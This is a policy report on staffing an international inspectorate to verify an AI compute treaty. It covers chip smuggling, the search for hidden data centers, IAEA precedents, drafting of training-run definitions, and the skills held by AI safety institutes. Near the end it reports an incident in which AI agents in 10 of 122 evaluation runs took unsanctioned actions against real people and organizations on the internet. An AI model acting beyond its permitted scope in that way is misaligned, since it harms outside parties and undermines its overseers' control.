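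Detecting other cases would take different skills. In a Florida case, prosecutors allege that the chips' buyer was a real-estate firm that had never completed a real-estate deal, which anyone examining its accounts could have seen. In Houston, workers allegedly replaced NVIDIA's markings with a nonexistent brand's, according to EconoTimes. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August over 130 servers and described a senior manager at NVIDIA as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If that is true, an inspectorate would rely on some industry records from companies whose staff may be helping the smugglers. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) announced another case in October.

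### How many people a government assigns to this

Staffing at the Bureau of Industry and Security gives some idea of how many people it takes to trace chips. In July 2026 the bureau's enforcement unit had 299 positions and 25 officials stationed overseas, according to the bureau's head, Kessler, in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026). Kessler told Congress that this was far too few and asked for 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. Besides chips, these staff pursue smuggled aircraft parts, firearms and toxins.

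The overseas officers carry out most of the bureau's end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a buyer has the goods and is using them as promised. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, they made about 88 percent of the bureau's 1,840 checks, which spanned 73 countries. The bureau had only 12 such officers that June, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). That averages about 135 checks per officer for the year, or more than two a week, which leaves little time to open boxes. Where the bureau has no officer, it sometimes flies in agents from the United States, its enforcement chief said in a talk reported by Export Compliance Daily (2024).

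Domestic agents are also overloaded. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) reports that they averaged 26 cases and 19 further leads each. The smuggling cases support this complaint, although an agency asking for money has reason to stress how busy it is. Peters (2026) testified in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement* that violators exploit the bureau's limited staff by diverting more goods through more complicated networks.

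The mix of jobs in the bureau's latest request is useful to anyone planning an inspectorate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* lists 290 more enforcement agents, 57 people to develop leads and prosecute cases, 40 officers abroad and 38 specialized engineers, which is more than seven new agents for each engineer. The engineers would decide whether a product needs a license and explain the technology in court.

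An international inspectorate would probably need a different mix of staff, since it could not arrest anyone or seize a company's bank records. It would have to get much of its evidence from member states' customs and police services, so some of its investigators would spend time persuading national officials to share files. The treaty could make this easier by requiring companies to report each sale. Dunlap, a former senior agent at the bureau, told Export Compliance Daily that better paperwork and end-use checks are more realistic than building enforcement features into chips, which would produce many false alarms (*Larger BIS budget would mean more outreach, enforcement*, 2025).

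Trade rules also determine how many records there are to trace. On November 16, 2026, the United States began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026). Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt. Analysts can compare each license application with what arrives. Customs records don't cover chips that a state makes and uses at home, so inspectors would need access to the factories to trace those.

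### Looking for the building

When tracing fails, an inspectorate can look for the data center where the chips ended up. At the power use assumed earlier, 50,000 chips need about 50 megawatts, and nearly all of that energy turns into heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests several ways to find such a site and describes ways to hide it.

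Commercial satellites can photograph objects less than a meter across, so analysts can see cooling units on a roof, new transformers and trucks delivering equipment. Infrared sensors detect waste heat. A state could respond by building underground and pumping the heat into a lake. Analysts can also look for unexplained demand in electricity data, though a data center beside a power plant could get its power without using the public grid. Purchases of chips, chillers and network equipment leave traces in customs and bank records, unless the buyer uses shell companies or locally made chips.

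Open sources may reveal a site more cheaply. A data center needs building permits and staff, so analysts search planning notices, company registers, local news and job advertisements. They need to know the local language and enough engineering to recognize what an odd-looking purchase order is for.

Insiders may know things that no sensor can detect. Wasil and colleagues propose secure channels for whistleblowers, legal protection and rewards. They cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalties. Rewards do not help a worker who cannot safely contact anyone, so the researchers also suggest regular interviews with staff. The people running such a program need to be able to judge whether a source is honest and keep that source's identity secret, perhaps for decades.

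### Combining weak signs

Each of these signs has innocent explanations, so analysts have to combine them. Suppose they find 200 unexplained buildings that each draw about 50 megawatts, and guess that one of them is an undeclared AI site. The odds for any given building are then 1 to 199. For each sign, the analysts estimate how much more common it is at AI sites than at other buildings and multiply the odds by that ratio:

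new odds = old odds × ratio for sign 1 × ratio for sign 2 × …

One building has heavy-duty liquid cooling, which the analysts expect at 90 percent of AI sites and 30 percent of the others, a ratio of 3. It draws steady power day and night, which they expect at 80 and 40 percent, a ratio of 2. A company with ties to the site has bought very fast network switches, which they expect at 50 and 2.5 percent, a ratio of 20. All these figures are invented, but the arithmetic is the real method:

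(1 ÷ 199) × 3 × 2 × 20 ≈ 0.6.

Odds of 0.6 to 1 mean a probability of about 38 percent, so the building is still more likely to have an innocent use, even though it looks very suspicious.

Even 38 percent may be too high. Multiplying the ratios assumes the signs are independent, but ordinary data centers tend to have both liquid cooling and steady power use. If the analysts treat those as a single sign with a ratio of 3, the probability drops to 23 percent. A reader of intelligence reports can make the same mistake by counting three reports as independent evidence when all three repeat one source.

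Analysts list the possible explanations for a suspicious building and look for evidence that would distinguish them, a method intelligence agencies teach as "analysis of competing hypotheses". A 50-megawatt building suspected of being an undeclared AI site might instead be an ordinary cloud data center or a cryptocurrency mine. All three need a substation, so a photograph of one does little to tell them apart. A mine usually has cheap sheds with fans, needs hardly any internet capacity and may shut down when electricity is expensive. If the building kept running through the year's highest prices, it is probably not a mine. A cloud data center is harder to rule out from outside, though the building's customers and network contracts may settle the question. It also helps to have a second analyst argue for the innocent explanation before anyone requests an inspection.

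These methods become much weaker if the state spreads its chips across many sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train a large model across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. Ten halls with 5,000 chips each would draw about 5 megawatts apiece, as many ordinary factories do, so the number of candidate buildings could grow from hundreds to many thousands. Harack and colleagues also note that satellites and espionage can reveal the broad pattern of a state's investment in chips and power, but not reliably what the chips are computing. Determining that requires someone to enter the site.

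### How the IAEA learned to look for what states leave out

Until 1991 the IAEA did little of this analysis. States declared their nuclear material, and inspectors visited the declared sites to check the accounts. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked the fuel at its Tuwaitha research center and found nothing missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enriching uranium for a bomb in other buildings there and at undeclared sites.

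The program came to light only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors sweeping powers to search the country. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, which led governments to greatly strengthen the system. The earlier inspectors had not been careless, but they had few means of finding out where to look. Their agreements allowed the agency to request special inspections at undeclared sites, though it had never done so.

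The reforms took most of the 1990s. In 1992 the IAEA's governing board reaffirmed the agency's right to request special inspections at undeclared sites. A review that began in 1993 separated the changes the agency could make under its existing agreements from those that needed new law. Environmental sampling needed no new law, and it became part of routine safeguards in 1996. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories examine the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. A few particles can show that someone enriched uranium in a room years earlier.

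The new law was the Model Additional Protocol, which the board approved in May 1997 but each state had to accept separately. It requires states to report much more, including research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make certain parts for enrichment equipment, and exports of specialized equipment. Inspectors may visit these additional places, often with 24 hours' notice. The IAEA reports that by June 2025, nearly three decades after the board's approval, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force.

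The extra reports were useful only if someone compared them with other information, so the agency needed more analysts. Commercial satellite images sharp enough to show individual buildings went on sale around 2000, and imagery analysis became a regular part of the agency's work. Today analysts in Vienna also study trade data and open sources. Software gathers much of this material, and an analyst decides whether each item is genuine and relevant. A "state evaluation group", made up of safeguards staff with different specialties, combines inspectors' findings with everything else the agency knows about a country.

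Each group also works out how the country might acquire material for a weapon and how long each route would take. The agency sorts the routes into those that would take up to two years, two to five years, and longer. It concentrates its checks on the shorter routes and on the most sensitive material. To make the estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped define a model undeclared facility and the equipment and know-how a state would need to build one.

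An AI inspectorate could borrow this method almost unchanged. A state might smuggle chips, make its own, divert some from declared sites or rent them abroad. For each route, analysts would estimate how long it would take to reach 10^26 operations and what traces it would leave. The inspectorate would need chip-production engineers and data-center builders as well as people trained in intelligence work.

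Environmental sampling has no good counterpart for AI, because computation leaves no particles to collect. Heat and power demand end when the operator switches off the chips, and the operator can erase the logs. An AI inspectorate would therefore depend more heavily than a nuclear one on purchase records and on finding the site while it is running. A training run may last only a few months, whereas the IAEA's shortest class of routes to material for a nuclear weapon covers those taking up to two years.

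Baker finds that the IAEA's system has had no known major failure in states that have accepted the protocol, while the older system repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. This record supports the reforms, but it can't include a program that nobody has found, and few of the states with protocols have tried to build weapons.

### Using intelligence from governments

The IAEA has no spies or satellites of its own, but governments do. Arms-control treaties call a state's own monitoring tools "national technical means". According to Baker, national intelligence agencies voluntarily give the IAEA tips, which it combines with its own more limited information to identify suspicious sites.

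Some of these tips have been very good. In 1992, samples from North Korea suggested that it had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two places where North Korea seemed to be hiding nuclear waste. The images persuaded the board to back a special inspection in February 1993. North Korea refused it, but the agency had identified the deception and could take the matter to the Security Council. Its inspectors would have had great difficulty finding those two places on their own.

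Other information has been false. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. One letter was signed in the name of a minister who had left office more than ten years earlier. The IAEA's staff checked such details, partly with ordinary internet searches, and its director general told the Security Council on March 7 that the documents were not authentic. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The IAEA was right because its own staff could examine the evidence, but it had no power over what governments did next.

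States also choose what to share and when. Israel bombed a building in Syria in September 2007, and the United States waited until April 2008 to give the IAEA its evidence that the building had been a nuclear reactor. The agency's head complained that inspectors could have checked the claim if they had heard about it earlier. By the time they visited, Syria had cleared the site, and it took the agency until 2011 to conclude that the building had very likely been a reactor.

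The main objection to state-supplied intelligence is that it could make the inspectorate less independent. Only a few governments can supply much of it, and they are more likely to report on rivals than on allies. They often forbid the inspectorate to show the evidence to the accused state, which then cannot answer it properly. An inspectorate that relies on these tips may also seem to be working for the governments that supply them. UN inspectors in Iraq faced that charge in the 1990s, along with accusations of espionage.

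The problem would be more serious under an AI treaty because the United States and China would probably be both the main suppliers of intelligence and the main suspects. Neither would accept a finding that rested on the other's secret photographs. But refusing all tips would be worse, because an inspectorate with a few dozen analysts has little chance of finding a well-hidden site in a country the size of China or the United States. A reasonable rule would let any member submit information but allow no finding of a violation based on that information alone. Analysts would record where each item came from, check it against commercial images and trade records, and ask who would gain if the inspectorate believed it. A tip that passed those checks would only have to justify a visit, during which inspectors could collect evidence that both governments could examine.

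## Drafting the rules that inspectors work under

Inspectors at a data center may do only what the host state has agreed to in writing, so whether a visit is worth making can depend on the wording. The most detailed draft for AI is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. One clause forbids inspectors to remove data from a training facility. This protects trade secrets, but because hashes are also data, a host could use the clause to stop the forensics examiner from leaving with the hashes that would expose a later change to the logs.

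Time limits can cause similar trouble. The test-ban treaty gives inspectors up to 72 hours after they reach the country to start work, and a lawyer looking for a precedent might copy that figure. Some traces of an underground nuclear explosion last for weeks, but a data-center operator can erase logs in minutes. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of MIRI's text, posted on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, allows 24 hours and lets officials search vehicles that leave the site in the meantime. Those searches might find chips, but they would not save the logs. The treaty also needs to require that records be preserved from the moment the host learns of the inspection, a rule that a lawyer who has never worked with logs could easily leave out.

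### Seven kinds of text

| Text | What it settles | A question it must answer for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions and counting rules | What the treaty limits and how to measure it | Does answering users' questions count toward the cap? |
| Inspection protocol | Where inspectors may go, when and with what equipment | May they put their own meter on the power supply? |
| Facility agreement | How the general rules apply at one site | Which cables get a network tap, and who repairs it? |
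| Operational manual | How inspectors carry out each task | Who generates the random numbers for a sample of chips? |
| Privileges and immunities | Protection from arrest, search and customs duties | May border guards search an inspector's laptop? |
| Confidentiality rules | Who may see what inspectors collect | May headquarters staff read customers' names in a log? |
| Report form | What the team records and who signs | Where does the host explain a missing chip? |

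Governments usually have to ratify a change to a treaty, which can take years, while their representatives can revise a manual in a meeting. Drafters therefore put lasting obligations in the treaty and technical detail in annexes and manuals. But if they leave too much to those texts, governments may ratify a treaty without knowing what they have accepted. MIRI's draft leaves the definition of a chip factory and the methods for monitoring one to unwritten annexes.

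### How the nuclear organizations arrange their rules

The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains very little about inspections. As Scher and colleagues note, each country separately settled the details with the IAEA. A state first signs a safeguards agreement, which for most states follows a standard model from the early 1970s. It then negotiates subsidiary arrangements, including an attachment for each nuclear facility.

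Under paragraph 76 of the model agreement, IAEA staff on a routine inspection can check records, take measurements and use cameras and seals without asking for new permission, but only at the "strategic points" listed in the subsidiary arrangements. Inspectors at Iraq's Tuwaitha center could therefore count fuel correctly while other work went on in buildings nearby.

The test-ban treaty has no such attachments for inspections, because nobody can know in advance where a suspicious explosion will happen. Its Protocol, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty Implementation Act* (1998), sets the same rules for every state. An inspection team may have up to 40 people in the country (more during drilling) and search up to 1,000 square kilometers. It may use only listed techniques, which range from visual observation to drilling.

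A closed list reassures the host but goes out of date. An AI protocol written two years ago would probably have left out Kimpson's current probe. MIRI's draft has an open list that a technical body can update, subject to a veto by the United States or China. An open list may be better while the methods are changing quickly, though either country could use its veto to block a method because it was too effective.

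An AI treaty would probably need both site-specific agreements and general rules. Declared data centers could have individual agreements like the IAEA's facility attachments, with the taps and meters marked on a floor plan. A suspected undeclared site would need general rules like those in the test-ban treaty's Protocol.

### Managed access

Managed access lets inspectors check a specific point while the host shields unrelated secrets. Under the test-ban Protocol, a host may cover equipment and limit radiation detectors to showing whether relevant kinds of radiation are present. It may also close off up to 50 square kilometers, in pieces of no more than four square kilometers each. The pieces must be at least 20 meters apart, so the host can't join them into one large closed area.

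Paragraph 94 entitles inspectors to place equipment up to the boundary of a closed area. If they can show that they cannot do their job from outside, some of them may enter to carry out specific tasks. The host keeps the final decision on access, but if it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors in another way.

Suppose a host closes a hall in a data center because the military uses it. Under a similar clause, inspectors could meter the hall's power cable and count the network links leaving it. At the earlier figure of about one kilowatt per chip, a hall that draws 200 kilowatts can run about 200 chips, too few to matter much. A hall that draws 20 megawatts could run 20,000, which would give inspectors good reason to ask for entry. An AI treaty should therefore limit the total power supply of closed rooms instead of their area, since one hall can hold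 enough chips for a forbidden run.

The rules on photographs would also need changes. The test-ban Protocol lets the host examine every picture and keep any part that shows an unrelated sensitive site. Drafters would have to decide whether a host could cut lines from a log in the same way, since this might remove the evidence. A better rule might let the host hide customers' names but not times, chip numbers or power readings. Under MIRI's earlier draft, inspectors must take "absolute care" with sensitive information, but that doesn't help them decide what they may copy.

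### A manual that has taken decades

The Protocol leaves the procedures for inspections to an operational manual. The test-ban treaty's preparatory body was circulating a 68-page first draft of one chapter in August 1998, according to the catalog entry for CTBTO's *On-site inspection operational manual* (1998). In 2009 the negotiators were still going through the manual topic by topic. A leaked American cable from that year, published by the New Zealand news site Scoop, has more than 80 paragraphs on subjects such as boundary marking and the inspectors' health and safety.

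The manual is still a draft, according to CTBTO's *On-site Inspection Procedures and Methodology*. Staff are also writing the more detailed manuals, standard procedures and work instructions that go under it.

A manual does not have to take 28 years. The treaty is not in force, so nobody has needed a final text, and the organization has trained people and held field exercises without one. But an AI treaty might take effect within months of its signing. MIRI's draft gives states 120 days to list their chip clusters and move them into declared sites. Inspectors would need at least a short manual by then, covering the chip count, cameras and logs, and they could add the newer methods later.

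The report form is easier to agree on. After a test-ban inspection, the team meets with the host to give its preliminary findings in a standard format, with a list of any samples it is taking away. The host's representative countersigns only to show that the host has seen the findings. The meeting must finish within 24 hours of the end of the inspection. An AI form could add columns for seal numbers and hashes.

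### Immunity and national law

Inspectors cannot work freely if the host can arrest them or search their papers. The test-ban Protocol gives inspectors in the host country much of the protection that diplomats have, though the head of the test-ban organization can waive an inspector's immunity if that immunity would obstruct justice. The Protocol also protects their records, samples and approved equipment. An AI treaty should explicitly include digital copies, or a border official might claim that a disk of logs is not covered.

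Separate agreements with host states protect the CTBTO's work at its monitoring stations, partly by exempting its equipment from taxes and customs duties. States have been slow to conclude them. Of the 89 states that host stations or laboratories, 50 have signed an agreement or arrangement, and only 42 of these are in force, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). An AI inspectorate could face similar delays if it had to negotiate with each state before bringing in its cameras.

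A treaty binds states, but companies run most data centers, so each state also needs a national law that makes companies cooperate. New Zealand's *Nuclear-Test-Ban Act 1999* lets a senior official demand information from anyone who can help clear up an ambiguity during an inspection. An AI version would also have to release companies from privacy laws and customer contracts that forbid them to show their logs to outsiders. Lawyers who know each country's laws need to see the protocol before governments sign it, because some constitutions may require a warrant for a search that the protocol would require them to allow.

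### Defining a training run

The earlier example of a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Its drafters have to say what a training run is, and they might begin with the number an inspector can most easily estimate:

> "Training run" means any computation on AI chips at one site. No training run may exceed 10^26 operations.

This rule catches lawful work. At the speeds assumed earlier, 100,000 chips that spend a month answering users' questions perform about 10^26 operations, so the operator of a popular chatbot could break the treaty without training anything. The rule also misses an obvious violation, in which a developer trains one model with 1.8 × 10^26 operations by doing 0.9 × 10^26 at each of two sites.

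A machine-learning engineer would point out that training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, while answering a question leaves them alone. The second draft uses this difference:

> "Training run" means any computation, at one or more sites, that adjusts the parameters of an AI model.

The chatbot is now safe, and the two sites count together. But in reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces many practice answers and then learns from the good ones. Producing the answers can take most of the computation but doesn't adjust any parameters. A developer who used 2 × 10^26 operations on practice answers and 0.4 × 10^26 on adjustments could report only the second figure. The developer could also stop just below the cap, save the model and call the next stage a new run.

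The drafters could respond by counting everything that went into the model:

> A training run's operations include all operations used to adjust a model's parameters or generate material for its training, from the first adjustment onward.

This closes both gaps but catches more lawful work. Suppose a hospital takes a free model that someone trained with 5 × 10^26 operations before the treaty and spends 10^21 adapting it to summarize patients' records. The hospital is over the cap as soon as it starts. A company that trains a model on old conversations with users would also have to count the computation that produced the chatbot's side of them. The fourth draft adds exceptions for both:

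> Count all operations, by anyone and at any site, used to adjust the model's parameters or to generate material for its training. Do not count answers delivered to independent users at their request. For a model that existed before the treaty, count only later operations, which may not exceed 10^24.

The hospital and the chatbot company can now continue. A dishonest developer could still set up a company to pose as an independent user and order a billion practice answers, so a forensic accountant should help define "independent". The protocol must also require developers to keep the records inspectors need to check any of this, including saved copies of the model and a list of where its training material came from. The drafters also need a rule for adding up operations on numbers of different precision.

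MIRI's draft deals with several of these problems. It defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, explicitly including reinforcement learning. It sets a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that predate the agreement. When operations use numbers of different precision, it counts either the actual number of operations or the equivalent in a common 16-bit format, whichever is higher. Its definitions do not specify whether successive runs on the same model count together toward a limit, so a developer might argue that ten runs of 0.9 × 10^23 operations are all allowed, though inspectors would have to approve each one and would probably notice.

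### Which chips to cover

Defining an AI chip is harder because ordinary chips can do the same calculations. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) covers powerful chips that "can be used to build" AI systems above a danger threshold. Given enough time and chips, gaming hardware could fit that definition. A narrower definition might cover only chips designed for AI, but a developer could then buy gaming hardware instead.

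Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from others, so they propose regulating clusters by their total computing power. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100s would have to be at a declared site. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second or work together over a network. According to MIRI, the thresholds should leave out most household and personal use.

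MIRI itself later found a gap in the first version and described it in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). A developer could spread thousands of chips over small sites, each below the limit, and train one model over the internet. The definition already banned this, since the chips would work together. But if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny any link to the others.

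MIRI's revision also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. NVIDIA's older A100 chip has about a third of an H100's computing power but can have the same 80 gigabytes of memory, so the first version allowed 50 A100s at an unregistered site, while the revision allows 16. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secret training and makes a developer use five times as many sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, also recommends limits on both memory and computing power, along with chip tracking and forensic accounting.

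The revision also covers more lawful users. A physics department with 20 of the older chips has the computing power of only about six H100s but must now put them under monitoring.

One objection to the draft is that even the original limit is too strict. Running at half speed, 16 H100s would need 1,000 to 2,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, depending on numerical precision. The drafters reply that better algorithms keep making small runs more powerful, and they chose a cluster size that would take about two years to reach their own cap of 10^24 operations. They also admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. A lower limit covers many more owners, and inspectors may therefore be unable to tell which of them have failed to register.

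### Who has to be at the table

Lawyers writing the definitions need help from a machine-learning engineer and a chip engineer, and from an experienced inspector who can ask how anyone would check each one. A data-center engineer would notice problems in clauses that look harmless. For example, MIRI's draft requires 14 days' notice and approval before anyone moves an AI chip, except in emergencies. A site that sends out one broken chip a day for repair would always have about 14 waiting to leave.

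Company representatives know which information is really secret, though they also have an interest in weak rules. Security officials need to judge what foreign inspectors might learn. Translators should join early, because the English and Chinese texts would probably have equal legal force. Someone should have the job of trying to cheat under each new draft, as MIRI's researcher did with a simulation of distributed training.

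These people need to work at the same time, because each change in the wording changes what inspectors must measure, and the limits of measurement may force another change. The CTBTO's preparatory body recognized this early. According to CTBTO records, ten task leaders brought draft reports to one of its first technical meetings, and national experts had already been able to contribute to those drafts from home.

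In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, before they had agreed on a reliable way to measure the size of a test. American officials later argued that estimates from seismic signals were too uncertain to show whether the Soviet Union was keeping to the limit. In 1988 scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, and the two governments then negotiated a new verification protocol. The treaty did not take effect until December 1990.

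## Which of these skills institute staff have

An AI inspectorate would need data-center engineers, forensic examiners, customs analysts, imagery analysts, lawyers and several other specialists. AI safety institutes employ some of these people. The British institute, AISI, is the best one to examine because it is large and has described its staff in some detail.

### The British institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to its June 2026 job advertisement, *Director AISI*. The others work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. Under the advertised structure, a chief research officer and a director of equal rank lead the institute together. The chief research officer runs the science, and the director runs policy, national security and operations.

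The British government has promised the AI Security Institute £240 million over four years, an average of £60 million a year, according to the science department's annual report (DSIT 2026). The institute gives a figure of £66 million a year on its website. By July it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

AISI's technical staff came from companies, universities and nonprofits. They study whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, how well safeguards hold up, and whether people can control a model that does not behave as intended. In 2024 AISI asked the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for permission to fill some posts without the usual open competition, partly because the AI skills it needed "could not be found across government", according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet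 a government priority* (2026). The Commission agreed and later extended the arrangement.

Much of AISI's leadership changed in 2026. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, returned in August to GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) names Henry de Zoete, a former government adviser who helped set up the institute, as the new director and Nate Burnikell as the new chief strategy officer. De Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) shows that AISI was calling both men its directors by the end of November. Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, a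 machine-learning researcher, is no longer chief scientist.

Burnikell had led AISI's research and evaluation teams, but both directors made their careers mainly in and around government. In its advertisement *Chief Research Officer*, AISI asked for someone with a significant body of original work on frontier AI. Neither advertisement mentions experience of inspections or arms control.

### The American center

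The American institute has changed its name twice since 2023. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Commerce Department. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It also assesses foreign models and looks for backdoors in them.

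This summer, for example, the center assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Studying a rival country's technology is a little closer to verification than most of AISI's work. But Z.ai had published the model for anyone to download, so the center's staff got no practice at finding something a government wanted to hide.

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's fiscal 2026 funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund.

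The Associated Press calls the center "tiny", and NIST's description gives no headcount, but the budget allows a rough estimate. IFP assumes that an employee costs about $350,000 a year in salary, benefits and overhead. It adds 10 percent for other overhead, then 18 percent for contracts and computing:

$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000 per employee.

At that rate, $10 million pays for 22 people and $15 million for 33. The actual number could be higher if other agencies lend staff without charge, or lower if posts are vacant. The $84 million that IFP thinks the center needs would pay for about 185 people, close to AISI's present size.

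Politicians have proposed several figures in between. The administration requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, and a House bill would provide $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

More money would not immediately fix the center's leadership turnover. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days. A successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. If the estimate above is right, those three are roughly a tenth of the staff. The center has also stopped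 publishing its research, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the remaining staff can do.

### Other institutes

The European Union's AI Office, unlike both, is a regulator. It can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models and fine them, so its staff have more reason than AISI's to expect an uncooperative company. According to the European Commission, the office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and technology specialists. But their legal work concerns companies under EU law, while a treaty inspector would be dealing with a foreign state.

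Japan placed its institute in a public agency that also works on cybersecurity, and Singapore gave the role to a research center at Nanyang Technological University. Neither host seems likely to have many customs or imagery analysts, but they may have useful network and hardware specialists. Australia's institute is much newer. Its first general manager, Kate Conroy, started in May 2026, according to the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026). The industry department said then that her team was still setting up the institute.

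### Comparing AISI's staff with the jobs

Job advertisements are useful evidence of skills, but they describe the people an institute wanted, who may differ from those it hired. They also omit staff who joined another way, such as officials on loan, and would not show that a model tester used to design chips. Some national-security staff may never be publicly identified.

The AI Security Institute's careers page recently listed no technical vacancies at all, so the lack of a hardware post there is not evidence that its staff lack hardware skills. The institute has also invited applications from people whose skills do not fit any current workstream.

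In the table, "absent" means only that a skill does not appear in AISI's description of its staff, in the research areas it gives as examples, or in its advertisements for leaders, cyber researchers and security engineers. Someone at AISI may still have the skill.

| Verification job | Skill present | Skill adjacent | Skill absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineer | Over 100 technical staff study and test large models | | |
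| Statistician | Evaluators plan repeated trials and estimate error rates | | |
| Cyber tester | A dedicated team builds hacking tasks and could attack inspection equipment | | |
| Digital forensics examiner | | Security staff investigate incidents on AISI's own systems | |
| Network engineer | | Infrastructure engineers run cloud systems, which involves few cables | |
| Intelligence analyst | | Threat-intelligence work concerns attacks using AI, not hidden buildings | |
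| Treaty negotiator | | The director has negotiated at an AI summit, but not an arms treaty | |
| Hardware-security engineer | | | The security posts concern software, and no listed research area covers chips |
| Data-center engineer | | | AISI's large computers are in other organizations' buildings |
| Chip-production engineer | | | No listed work concerns chip factories |
| Forensic accountant or customs analyst | | | The nearest experience is one leader's earlier job in a supply-chain policy unit |
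| Imagery analyst | | | No listed work uses satellite images |
| Treaty lawyer | | | The policy staff advise ministers; no listed duty involves drafting treaty text |

An incident at the AI Security Institute in July illustrates two of these entries. According to the institute's *Incident Report*, evaluators ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with AI agents, using several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet.

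An evaluator would separate the models before concluding that agents misbehave 8 percent of the time, because one model might account for most of the 10 runs with misbehavior. Inspectors face the same difficulty when swapped chips are concentrated in a few servers. Someone who plans evaluations should be able to learn chip sampling quickly.

The forensic work carries over less well. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, declared an incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering what the agents had done. Tracing the agents' actions afterward must have taken many of the skills an examiner uses on a data center's logs. But the team had full access to its own computers, had no reason to suspect that a hostile government had edited the records, and didn't have to persuade another owner to accept its copies.

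Another group at the AI Security Institute does work closer to that part of the job. The institute's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* describes work on digital signatures, attestation (proving what software a machine is running) and checking that files are genuine. These engineers could help design a system for handling an inspectorate's evidence, but they would need a hardware specialist to tell them whether someone had tampered with the chip that produced the evidence.

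The institute's intelligence staff should not be counted as analysts of undeclared sites. In *Cyber Security researcher*, the AI Security Institute welcomes threat-intelligence experts but wants them to study new cyber risks from AI. Its *Strategy Lead* lists a national-security background as desirable for a policy job. Such people know how to weigh a doubtful report and probably know whom to call at an intelligence agency, but finding an unexplained 50-megawatt building takes different training.

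De Zoete was one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. He therefore has useful experience getting governments to agree on a text about AI, but the summit's commitments were voluntary, so nobody had to write an inspection clause.

AISI's strengths would matter least at the beginning of a treaty, when inspectors would be needed to count chips, install cameras and copy logs. AISI staff have only related skills for some of this work and lack the skills for the rest.

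### Borrowing the missing people

An institute could draw on other parts of government for people it does not employ. In the United States, the export-control bureau whose agents trace smuggled chips belongs to the same department as CAISI. The Energy Department's laboratories run some of the world's largest supercomputers and have spent decades developing equipment to monitor nuclear treaties. Intelligence agencies have imagery analysts, and the State Department has treaty lawyers.

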